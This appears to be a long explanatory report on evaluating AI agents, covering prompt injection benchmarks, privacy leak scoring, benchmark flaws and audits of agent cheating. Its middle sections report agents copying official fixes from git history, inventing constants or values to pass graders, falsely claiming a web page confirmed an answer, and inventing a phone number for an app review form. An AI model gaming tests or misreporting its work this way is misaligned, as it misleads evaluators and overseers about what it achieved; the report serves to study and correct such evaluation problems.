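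Newer models are harder to attack. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. When Opus 5 worked as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. This result is strong, but it comes from the model's developer and the sample is small. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, attacks with a true success rate of 2.3% would fail in all 129 about one time in twenty. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

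None of these figures measures how often the agents finished the user's task while under attack. A buyer can tell that Opus 5 is harder to attack than Opus 4.8, but not whether it also stops work more often when it detects something suspicious.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

Agents can also leak information when nobody attacks them. Privacy tests need a rule for what counts as a leak, because many tasks require an agent to share personal information. A test that penalized every appearance of a phone number would penalize an agent for giving a customer's number to a courier who needs to call.

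Many researchers use contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting where somebody shared it. For example, a patient expects a clinic to put a symptom in the medical record, not in a note to the payments department. The clinic breaks that expectation if it writes such a note, even if the note never leaves the building.

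An agent can break people's privacy expectations when it acquires information, passes it on or reveals it. In a clinic, it might open medical records it doesn't need, copy a diagnosis into another department's system, or mention the diagnosis to the wrong person. A test that checks only the agent's final reply would miss the first two.

Hu and colleagues describe several tests of these flows. ConfAIde tests how models judge whether sharing information would be appropriate. PrivacyLens also tests agents' actions, and found that a model's stated judgments about privacy may not predict them. AgentLeak checks the messages agents send each other, the memory they share and the information they enter into tools.

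### How ToolPrivacyBench counts leaks

ToolPrivacyBench focuses on the information agents pass on. Hu and colleagues wrote 1,150 business tasks and adapted another 1,000 from existing benchmarks, including τ-bench. For each task, they listed the private facts involved and marked which tools needed each one. The table shows their clinic example, in which "handoff" means a note to the next team.

| Private fact | Registration | Payment | Prescription | Notification | Handoff |
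|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phone number | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Symptom | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Insurance type | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Last digits of card | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Medication pickup ID | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Progress of the case | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent works with simulated business systems that log everything it enters. Afterwards, the evaluation software looks for private facts in the logs, including reworded ones, and calculates:

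over-disclosure rate = forbidden disclosures made ÷ forbidden disclosures possible

The clinic table has 20 forbidden combinations. Suppose an agent uses each tool once and makes forbidden disclosures only in the handoff, where it includes the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and card digits. That is 5 of 20 possible forbidden disclosures, a rate of 25%. In one real run, GPT-5.5 put all five of those facts and the clinic department into an administrative summary and a handoff note.

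The formula has two weaknesses. First, extra tool calls that leak nothing can lower the rate. Five more such registration calls would add 20 possible disclosures and halve the same agent's rate to 12.5%, although the handoff note would reveal just as much. Second, the formula covers only what the agent enters into tools, so an agent that opens more records than it needs gets no penalty unless it copies something from them.

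Hu and colleagues also score usefulness, so an agent can't do well by withholding everything:

task success = (outcome × steps completed × required facts delivered)^(1/3)

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the paper reports the result out of 100. If any part is zero, the whole score is zero. The table shows results for four of the nine agents on the 1,150 tasks the team wrote. The leak index averages the over-disclosure rate with four related rates, one of which gives more weight to sensitive facts.

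| Model | Task success | Over-disclosure rate | Leak index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7 | 27.8% | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.8 | 18.4% | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.5 | 16.5% | 19.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 92.3 | 28.6% | 28.0 |

All nine agents had a task success score above 92 and a leak index above 19. Better privacy didn't require much loss of usefulness. GPT-5.5 came within a point of Kimi K2.5 on task success and leaked much less, while GLM 5.1 did worse than GPT-5.5 on both.

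Most of the leaks happened when one part of a business was updating another. Agents made 51% of the forbidden disclosures possible in support tickets and 35% of those possible in handoffs. More than 80% of the messages, descriptions and work notes they wrote contained at least one fact that the recipient didn't need. A test limited to fields such as "phone number" or "amount" would have missed these facts.

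The over-disclosure rate is easier to trust than the index. According to the paper's formulas, the part of the index that measures leaks in free text can't be higher than the over-disclosure rate, because it counts only some of the same leaks and divides by the same total. Yet it is higher for every agent. For GPT-5.5, it is 29.7%, while the over-disclosure rate is 18.4%. Either the formula or the figures must be wrong. The rules for what counts as a leak are also partly a matter of judgment. When two people independently relabelled a sample of almost 22,000 combinations of fact and tool, they agreed on 93%. The agents never saw these rules and had to infer them from the task and the tools.

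Hu and colleagues also combine usefulness and privacy into one score:

combined score = task success × (1 − leak index ÷ 100)

An agent that refuses everything scores zero. But like CLEAR's composite, this score can hide a trade-off between task success and leaks. Kimi K2.5, which scores 70.6, would tie with an agent that had a task success score of 70.6 and never leaked anything.

Counting an agent's disclosures can miss privacy leaks, because outsiders may be able to infer a private fact from the agent's choices even if the agent never states it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger controls against this inference also made agents less useful.

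### Should security have a separate audit?

Researchers seldom record these measures, even for agents built for security work, which often read code and logs that an attacker may have written. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on such agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026. Only 10% reported an attack success rate, and 6% tested resistance to prompt injection. The trade-off between security and usefulness was measured in 4%, and overhead, the extra time or computing that a safeguard needs, in 3%.

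One argument for auditing security separately is that specialists can keep their attacks secret, which a public benchmark can't do for long. They can also check details of a particular company's setup that no benchmark of standard tasks covers, such as which passwords an agent holds and which systems it can reach. Qi and colleagues likewise argue that trustworthiness has to be judged for the whole system, not just the model's individual replies.

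These are good reasons for audits, but existing audit checklists may have large gaps. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. They expected an average of at least 2 on a three-point scale, but coverage of data leakage averaged 1.34. The result is only a rough guide because the team used generative AI to draw up the list of threats, which an expert then checked.

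A separate audit can also miss a safeguard's effect on usefulness unless the auditors measure it. Suppose one team had tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro for accuracy without the PIGuard filter, and another had tested its security with the filter on, using only AgentDojo's fixed attack. The first would have reported 89.5% usefulness and the second a 0.0% attack success rate. Both reports would have been correct, but a buyer who combined them would wrongly expect both results from the same setup, because turning on the filter reduces usefulness to 54.4%. Separate teams can avoid this by testing the same version of the agent with the same safeguards, and by having the auditors rerun the ordinary tasks.

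## The case that benchmarks misstate real performance

All the measures described so far depend on a benchmark's tasks and grader. If the grader marks a correct flight booking as wrong, the agent's measured accuracy falls, its cost per solved task rises, and its stated confidence looks too high. Some critics conclude that adding measures to a flawed benchmark only produces more flawed numbers. They would first check construct validity, which is whether an agent that scores high has the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

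Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that scores can be too high or too low because they mix an agent's ability with accidents of the test environment. Several of them also worked on HAL and the reliability metrics, and they think such measures solve part of the problem but not all of it.

### Flaws that lower scores

A faulty answer key can fail an agent that did the job correctly. Cuadron and colleagues found faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that every agent they compared was more accurate on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set. The faulty tasks may also have been harder, which would explain part of the difference.

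The table shows how a wrong answer key would affect an invented agent's results. The agent has an 80% chance of solving any task, always states 80% confidence and costs $1 per run. When users reword their requests, its chance of success falls to 60%. In the last column, the answer key is wrong for 10 of the 50 tasks, so the grader fails every run on those tasks.

| Measure | Correct key | Wrong key for 10 of 50 tasks |
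|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 64% |
| Cost per solved task | $1.25 | $1.56 |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency (long run) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The wrong answer key makes the agent look overconfident, even though its confidence matches its true success rate exactly. The key also makes the agent look more consistent than it is, because failing a task every time counts as consistent. The robustness score doesn't change, because it compares two accuracies and the wrong key lowers both by the same proportion.

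Rabanser and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On the clean tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, with the largest gains in calibration, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. The critics' claim is therefore too broad. A wrong answer key badly distorts some measures, barely affects others, and has no effect on the number of tokens per run.

Faults in the test environment can also lower scores. Kapoor and colleagues looked for them in HAL's logs using Docent, a tool in which a language model searches for behaviour that matches a written description. They applied it to 1,634 runs, about 7.5% of HAL's total, on three benchmarks: SciCode, AssistantBench (web research) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers). In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a software package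 it couldn't import. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, since an agent can get past a browser crash and then give a wrong answer.

In the reliability study's GAIA tests, the researchers' agent failed every task with an Excel file because of one missing import, according to Princeton University. Anyone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was bad at spreadsheets.

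Conflicting instructions had a similar effect on AssistantBench. The benchmark tells an agent to return a blank answer if it can't find the information, but the scaffold told it to return an answer and record the failure in a separate field. Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as their answer. The benchmark also tells agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer it had found because it wasn't sure, so its score partly reflected caution.

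### Flaws that raise scores

An agent can also pass a task because its scaffold contains the answer. τ-bench's official code includes a scaffold that puts worked examples in the agent's prompt. Kapoor and colleagues analyzed HAL's logs and found that some of these examples came from the test itself. They had already paid for the runs, but they dropped that scaffold from their results.

Agents with web access may find a benchmark's answers online. In eight AssistantBench cases, an agent found the official answer in a published copy of the dataset or in a research paper. The true number may be higher, because Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the runs that Docent flagged. Their check shows how often the flags were right, but not how many cases Docent missed.

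The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from contamination of a model's training data. A model can't have trained on a benchmark that came out after its release, but an agent built on that model can still look up the answers during the test.

The reliability researchers found three such leaks in their own GAIA set-up:

- Each task's input file contained the correct answer. The software passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could also open the folder where the file was stored.
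- The file paths of attachments included the name of the benchmark, which told the agent what to search for.
- Agents went straight to websites that host copies of the GAIA answers.

The researchers removed the answers from the input files, took the benchmark's name out of the paths and blocked the best-known sites that host copies. Blocking sites is the weakest fix, because anyone can post another copy and many GAIA tasks require the web.

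Some agents make up results that satisfy the grader. In HAL's logs, agents on CORE-Bench and SciCode wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench 2.1 task that revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent put an invented constant into its calculation, got a result that began with those characters, and passed.

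A score can be too high even when an agent does nothing improper, because a grader may check less than the real job requires. SWE-bench, for example, runs a project's tests on each repair. According to the essay version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the projects' maintainers would not accept most of the repairs that pass.

### Audits of cheating

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, which publishes SWE-Bench Pro, audited 3,810 passing runs on that benchmark and four others to see whether the agents had earned their passes. They counted an unearned pass as a violation only if the log showed how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that doing so affected the grade or was meant to.

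Some unearned passes did not meet that standard. On MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, an agent retrieved only the opening words of a web page and then falsely claimed that the page confirmed its answer, but the log contained no evidence that the agent was exploiting the grader.

In the audit, a program first searched each log for warning signs. One language model then judged the run, another challenged the verdict, and a third settled any disagreement. To check the process, two of the researchers sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. The match is encouraging, but runs that two people agree on are probably easier to judge than the rest.

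The table shows the results for SWE-Bench Pro. The first two models from each company had passed the same tasks, and the newest model passed fewer of them. A task counts as a violation if any passing run on it involved one, so the share of runs with violations may be lower.

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
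| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Many of the violations involved git history, the record of changes to a software project. The history in the test environment sometimes still included the official fix, which the agent could copy.

The drop in the newest models' violation rate doesn't prove that they are more honest. Luo and colleagues used runs from test set-ups that differed in whether the agent could reach the git history or the internet, and those differences may explain some of the drop. The drop isn't just a result of the newer models passing fewer tasks, because Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed.

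A newer model can score lower than its predecessor because it cheats less. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. On accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 would seem worse at repairing software, though it may only have stopped copying the fixes.

Cheating rates differ so much between benchmarks that subtracting a standard percentage would not correct the scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 13% of tasks, far below its rate on SWE-Bench Pro. Luo and colleagues cite similar contrasts in other audits. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model looked up the fix in the original project in 57%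 of them and took it from git history in 9%.

Other auditors search for weaknesses before any agent exploits them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Luo and colleagues report that BenchJack, their automated system, found 219 flaws in 10 popular agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving the intended tasks. This shows how much cheating is possible, but an audit of logs is still needed to see how much agents have actually cheated.

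NIST warns that the problem may grow if more capable models are better at finding new ways to cheat, but the figures for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that this isn't inevitable.

### Open-world evaluation

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues propose a different kind of test, called open-world evaluation. Evaluators give an agent one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting with live websites and services. People can help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and they judge it mainly by reading its logs.

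The definition is loose enough to include Anthropic's experiment in having Claude agents write a C compiler, which took place in a closed environment but was a single long task with a detailed written analysis. The experiment cost about $20,000.

The main argument for such tests is that developers can train a model on any task precise enough for a program to grade. Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, also supports training models. High scores may therefore show that a model has practised similar tasks, not that it can handle the messier tasks people face at work.

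Open-world tests can also reveal abilities that benchmarks miss. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to block bots, can end a benchmark run even if the agent could have done the rest of the task. In an open-world test, a person solves the puzzle and the agent carries on. Kapoor and colleagues want to find the best an agent can do with enough money and support, because what is expensive and needs help today may soon be cheap and common.

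These tests can expose problems that pass-or-fail grading would miss. Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop, setting prices and serving real customers. In a later test by Wall Street Journal staff, people persuaded the agent to give everything away.

### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX to carry out open-world evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the steps around the code than in the code itself. These steps included publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and passing its review.

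The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model costs, and the team did two practice runs that didn't involve Apple's review system. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it.

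The agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it for review. Apple approved it 10 days later. The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to check every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to monitor the review and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

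A benchmark would probably have recorded one success at a cost of $1,000. That figure would badly mislead anyone estimating how cheaply a spammer could flood the App Store. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published the results.

People intervened five times. Four of these resulted from Apple's rules or faults in the set-up, such as a crash in OpenClaw. The researchers counted only the other one as avoidable. It happened when the agent couldn't find login details they had already given it.

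The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app, and the researchers found the fake number only when they later reviewed the logs. The finished app works well apart from a sound switch that does nothing. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could respond to criticism.

### Two attempts at AI research

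A later CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), had a much less favourable result. It took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have memorized the answers or found them online. Each paper shared some authors with the CRUX study. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed.

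Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 in model credits and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing almost every technical fault without help. Their research judgment was much weaker. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. One of their AI reviewers, the one built into the set-up, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded to reviews by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach, and both finished with more than half their model credits unspent.

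Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the choice of model or scaffold caused them. Both companies have released stronger models since, so the study describes agents from mid-2026.

Before the experiment, nine of the 11 expert collaborators who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, which agents already do on many benchmarks, but most of them correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts in the research.

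### What a few runs can show

One success proves that an agent can do a task, but not that it usually will. A few failures are weak evidence that it can't, since an agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world tests can't rank agents, because the difference between two runs of the same agent may be larger than the difference between two agents. They recommend also reporting, where possible, the success rate for a given budget or pass@k for a large k.

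Human help makes it harder to tell what the agents achieved alone. In the research study, people fixed a fault in OpenClaw, gave the agents an extra 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. The team documented each intervention, so readers can judge how much it mattered, but another team might have helped more or less.

Reviewers can also introduce bias. The authors who reviewed the agents' papers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that other experts could check them, but they had to keep the logs and the agent's paper for one project private because the original paper was still unpublished.

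Other researchers can't repeat an open-world test exactly, because websites and review procedures change. Live internet access also brings back the problem of agents finding answers online. For example, a future agent asked to publish an iPhone app could read the CRUX team's published logs. Unpublished research questions avoid this problem only until the papers come out.

Reading the logs does not guarantee finding every problem either, because those of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than a person can read.

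### Repairing benchmarks

Benchmark builders can reply that log analysis also lets them repair their tests. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that sharing tasks and tools openly helps builders update evaluations more often. Terminal-Bench's team announced in its *Leaderboard integrity update* that an AI judge would check every passing run in a submission, and that submitters could challenge its findings. Checklists such as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist are meant to prevent flaws before a benchmark is released.

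Model developers can also help fix benchmarks. The developers of Laguna M.1 and XS.2 found that all four agent benchmarks they used were open to cheating through git history or web searches (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026). They removed the git history, sent the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers, and reported scores only from the patched versions.

A repair to a benchmark task can fail even if it blocks the original method of cheating. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues stopped agents from reading a protected file through git history. Repeating the recorded attempt no longer worked, but one of seven new attempts found another copy of the file in the test environment. After the researchers deleted that copy and ran the task again, no agent reached the file, and one passed legitimately.

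After blocking a shortcut, benchmark builders also have to check that the task is still solvable. In a robotics task from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, three models had each downloaded a description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct. They had used different websites, so Luo and colleagues cut off internet access. In three new attempts per model, only Fable 5 passed, and only once, which showed that the task was harder but could still be solved honestly.

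Luo and colleagues repaired only three tasks in this way, too few to show that the method would work across a whole benchmark. Another project they describe, the hacker-fixer loop, examined 1,968 tasks and found that an agent that knew only the task description could cheat on 16% of them. Its repairs cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark, KernelBench, from 62% to 0%.

These efforts mostly focus on passes that agents didn't earn. If builders read only the logs of passing runs, they won't find the correct booking that a faulty answer key rejected or the spreadsheet task that failed because of a missing import. Their repairs would then correct only the scores that were too high. Kapoor and colleagues found the crashing browsers and conflicting instructions because HAL's analysis included failed runs.

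Repairing a benchmark also makes its new scores hard to compare with old ones, so builders have to rerun older models or start a new ranking. Further repairs are likely because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, some flaws become obvious only when a more capable model finds a shortcut.

A repaired benchmark is still the better way to choose between two agents, since both can attempt the same tasks many times. But an open-world test, unlike a benchmark, can show how they would handle work that no program can grade, and it may also reveal mistakes nobody thought to test for. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using open-world tests to find tasks for new benchmarks. A benchmark for app submission, for instance, could now check whether the agent gives Apple a real phone number.

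## Do the other qualities improve as accuracy rises?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 agents and concluded that about two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their published scores are more mixed, with some qualities rising closely with accuracy and others hardly at all. The size of the lag also depends on how one measures it. This matters to buyers because, if reliability always rose with accuracy, they could learn most of what they need from an accuracy leaderboard, and testing agents with repeated runs and reworded requests would cost money and add little.

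### The 15-model study

The agents used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.2 ran at two reasoning settings. All the agents attempted the same GAIA questions and τ-bench airline tasks, with one scaffold for each benchmark.

The table covers six of the study's twelve metrics. The last column gives each metric's correlation with accuracy across the 15 agents, calculated from Princeton University's published scores. A correlation of 1 means the metric rises exactly in step with accuracy, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

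| Metric | Lowest score | Highest score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Rule compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

With only 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance.

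Rule compliance and calibration improved most. The newest models broke far fewer rules, although charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Claude models' stated confidence matched their success rate most closely. But every agent was overconfident on τ-bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only agent that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

Agents became better calibrated but still could not reliably tell which tasks they had failed. Discrimination hardly improved on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. It rose on τ-bench, but from such a low level that for most models, discarding the least confident answers worked no better than discarding answers at random. The most accurate of the 15 agents, which solves 80.0% of tasks, ties for the lowest discrimination score at 0.54, barely above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

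Eight agents, including the least accurate one, scored a perfect 1.00 for robustness to faults. A metric this close to its maximum can't show improvement, and the faults may have been too mild to reveal differences between the agents. *Claw-Eval* (2026) used harsher faults, with up to 60% of tool calls returning an error or a slow response, and ran three models three times on each task. The chance of at least one success hardly changed, but the chance of three successes fell sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GLM-5-Turbo under normal conditions but lost nearly twice as much when faults were added, so the better agent was less robust.

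Robustness to rewording had almost no relationship with accuracy. Most leading models lost little accuracy when requests were reworded on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leaves few valid actions, so a slight misreading has little effect. On an open research question, the same misreading can start the agent on a completely different search.

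### Consistency and model size

Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency stayed low and that the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Improvement is hard to judge from this metric, because an agent also scores well if it fails the same tasks every time. The least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

One way to correct for this is to compare how much an agent's results vary between runs with the most they could vary at its level of accuracy:

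share of possible variation = (1 − outcome consistency) ÷ (4 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

In the long run, this share is 0 for the steady agent described earlier, which always solves the same tasks, and 1 for the erratic one. The least accurate of the 15 agents has a share of 0.36 and drops to twelfth place. The four most accurate agents have shares between 0.20 and 0.29. Only one of the other eleven falls in that range, and the other ten have shares between 0.31 and 0.45. The calculation is rough because the published scores average two benchmarks, but it suggests that the most accurate agents really were steadier.

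Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Its explanation is that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so it varies more between runs. Another possibility is that smaller models fail more tasks on every run, which raises their consistency score.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) ran 13 models four times on each task and compared how many tasks they solved at least once with how many they solved every time. The eight weaker models solved many more tasks at least once than every time, even on the easier version of the tasks.

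### How far reliability lags

Accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents, so ranking the agents by either one gives nearly the same order. The claim that reliability lags is therefore about how fast it rises. Accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but these ranges are hard to compare because the two are measured on different scales.

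A weak agent can score close to zero on accuracy and still get a high reliability score, because even weak agents score high on some components of reliability. The least accurate agent, for example, scores 0.92 for robustness. It has 83 percentage points of accuracy left to gain but only 0.31 of reliability. The most accurate agent, whose reliability is 0.85, closes 76% of that accuracy gap and 52% of the reliability gap. Reliability still improves less than accuracy on this comparison, but the difference is much smaller than the raw ranges suggest.

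The choice of scale matters even more for forecasts. In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Their view implies comparing ratios of shortfalls, and by that measure reliability again improves less than accuracy, but it does improve. The least accurate agent fails 4.2 times as often as the most accurate one, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 2.1 times as large.

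Predictability accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.18 gap in reliability between the top and bottom agents. Predictability in these totals is the Brier metric, which depends partly on accuracy, so an agent's score can rise even if it gets no better at recognizing its own limits.

Suppose an agent always states 80% confidence. Its penalty is 0.04 for a success, since (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and 0.64 for a failure. Its score is therefore:

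Brier metric = 0.36 + 0.6 × accuracy

This agent would score 0.46 at 16.7% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%. The real agents with those accuracies scored 0.43 and 0.81. Across all 15 agents, the formula's result differs from the published score by 0.04 on average. Most of the measured gain in predictability could therefore have come from agents solving more tasks while staying about as confident. Calibration can improve in the same way, because an overconfident agent becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises toward its confidence.

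The largest source of variation in Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score is tied to accuracy, which weakens their argument because it needs the two to be separate. It also means that defenders of accuracy can't use the 0.92 correlation as proof that accurate agents are reliable, since accuracy is already built into the reliability score.

### CORE-Bench after saturation

Comparing agents that have almost the same accuracy is a cleaner test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looks for differences between agents on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce a result. The best agents were close to 100% accuracy. Researchers usually move to a harder benchmark at that point, but the team repaired this one instead.

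They searched the logs for runs in which the grade didn't match the agent's work. Of the 45 tasks, 15 contained errors and 20 allowed a shortcut, including four that had both problems. One question asked for the highest value on a graph, but the answer key gave the lowest. Another asked for the label of the blue line in a plot. An agent could guess the answer without running the paper's code, because a common plotting library assigns colours in a fixed order. Weaker agents had rarely exposed such flaws because they usually got stuck earlier on incompatible software versions. The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 new ones, which left 39.

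The best agents' scores were still close together after the repair. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in one scaffold, and five agents built on OpenAI's Codex CLI solved 38, or 97.4%. A difference of one task is almost no evidence of which is better. The leading agents were also too close to rank on 19 further tasks, most from fields the original benchmark didn't cover, such as physics and engineering.

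They did differ in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort reached 97.4% for about 60% less than GPT-5.4 at high effort.

Nadgir and colleagues then ran five Codex CLI agents, using models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times on each task. The more accurate agents were more consistent in both their results and the number of tokens they used. This is the study's best evidence that reliability improves with accuracy, but it covers only five agents from one developer.

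Part of the finding also follows from arithmetic. An agent with 85% accuracy can't have an outcome consistency below 0.49, and one with 97% accuracy can't go below 0.88, because the outcomes of an agent that almost always succeeds can't vary much. No such limit applies to token use, so the token use result is more informative.

The agents' confidence estimates did not improve along with their accuracy. They succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of only 32.1%. That gap limits their calibration score to at most about 0.39, close to the 0.36 of the least accurate agent in the 15-model study. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, even though failed commands were unrelated to the final result. None of the five agents could distinguish its successes from its failures better than chance.

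The wording of the question may have contributed. The prompts in the 15-model study include an instruction to consider whether the agent encountered errors, and a similar prompt would encourage an agent to lower its confidence score for problems it had already fixed. Whatever the cause, a company that used these scores to decide which answers a person should check would waste a lot of time on correct ones.

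### A trial with people

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized trial, because a benchmark doesn't show whether an accurate agent helps the person using it. Five of the authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They made 50 attempts, half with help from GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. The trial randomly assigned who attempted each paper and whether they had the agent. Without the agent, they could search the web but not use generative AI.

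Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long as attempts with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, the agent did all the work once the person had started it. The agent left 2 of 114 obstacles unresolved, compared with 11 of 60 for people working alone.

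The result is encouraging, but the participants co-wrote the study and knew when they were using the agent. The trial measured time but not correctness because the team had no verified answers to check the reproductions against. Half the papers had won awards at major conferences and may have had better code than most papers do.

The trial tested only one agent, so it provides little evidence about whether usefulness rises with accuracy. Testing that would require a trial in which people work with several agents of different accuracy. An especially interesting addition would be two equally accurate agents, one that asks for help at sensible moments and one that continues with a mistaken approach.

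### Newer models

The 15-model study includes none of the models that now lead most benchmarks, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Several later studies include some of them, but mostly measure repeated success.

The four models compared earlier on Li and colleagues' business tasks rank in the same order on average success and on success in all 20 runs. However, Astra and Kimi-K3 have similar average success but differ widely on success in all 20 runs. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming in a game engine, found a rank correlation of 0.90 between accuracy and success on all five attempts. Accuracy is therefore a good guide to how a whole group of agents will rank on consistency, but it is little help in choosing between two agents with similar accuracy.

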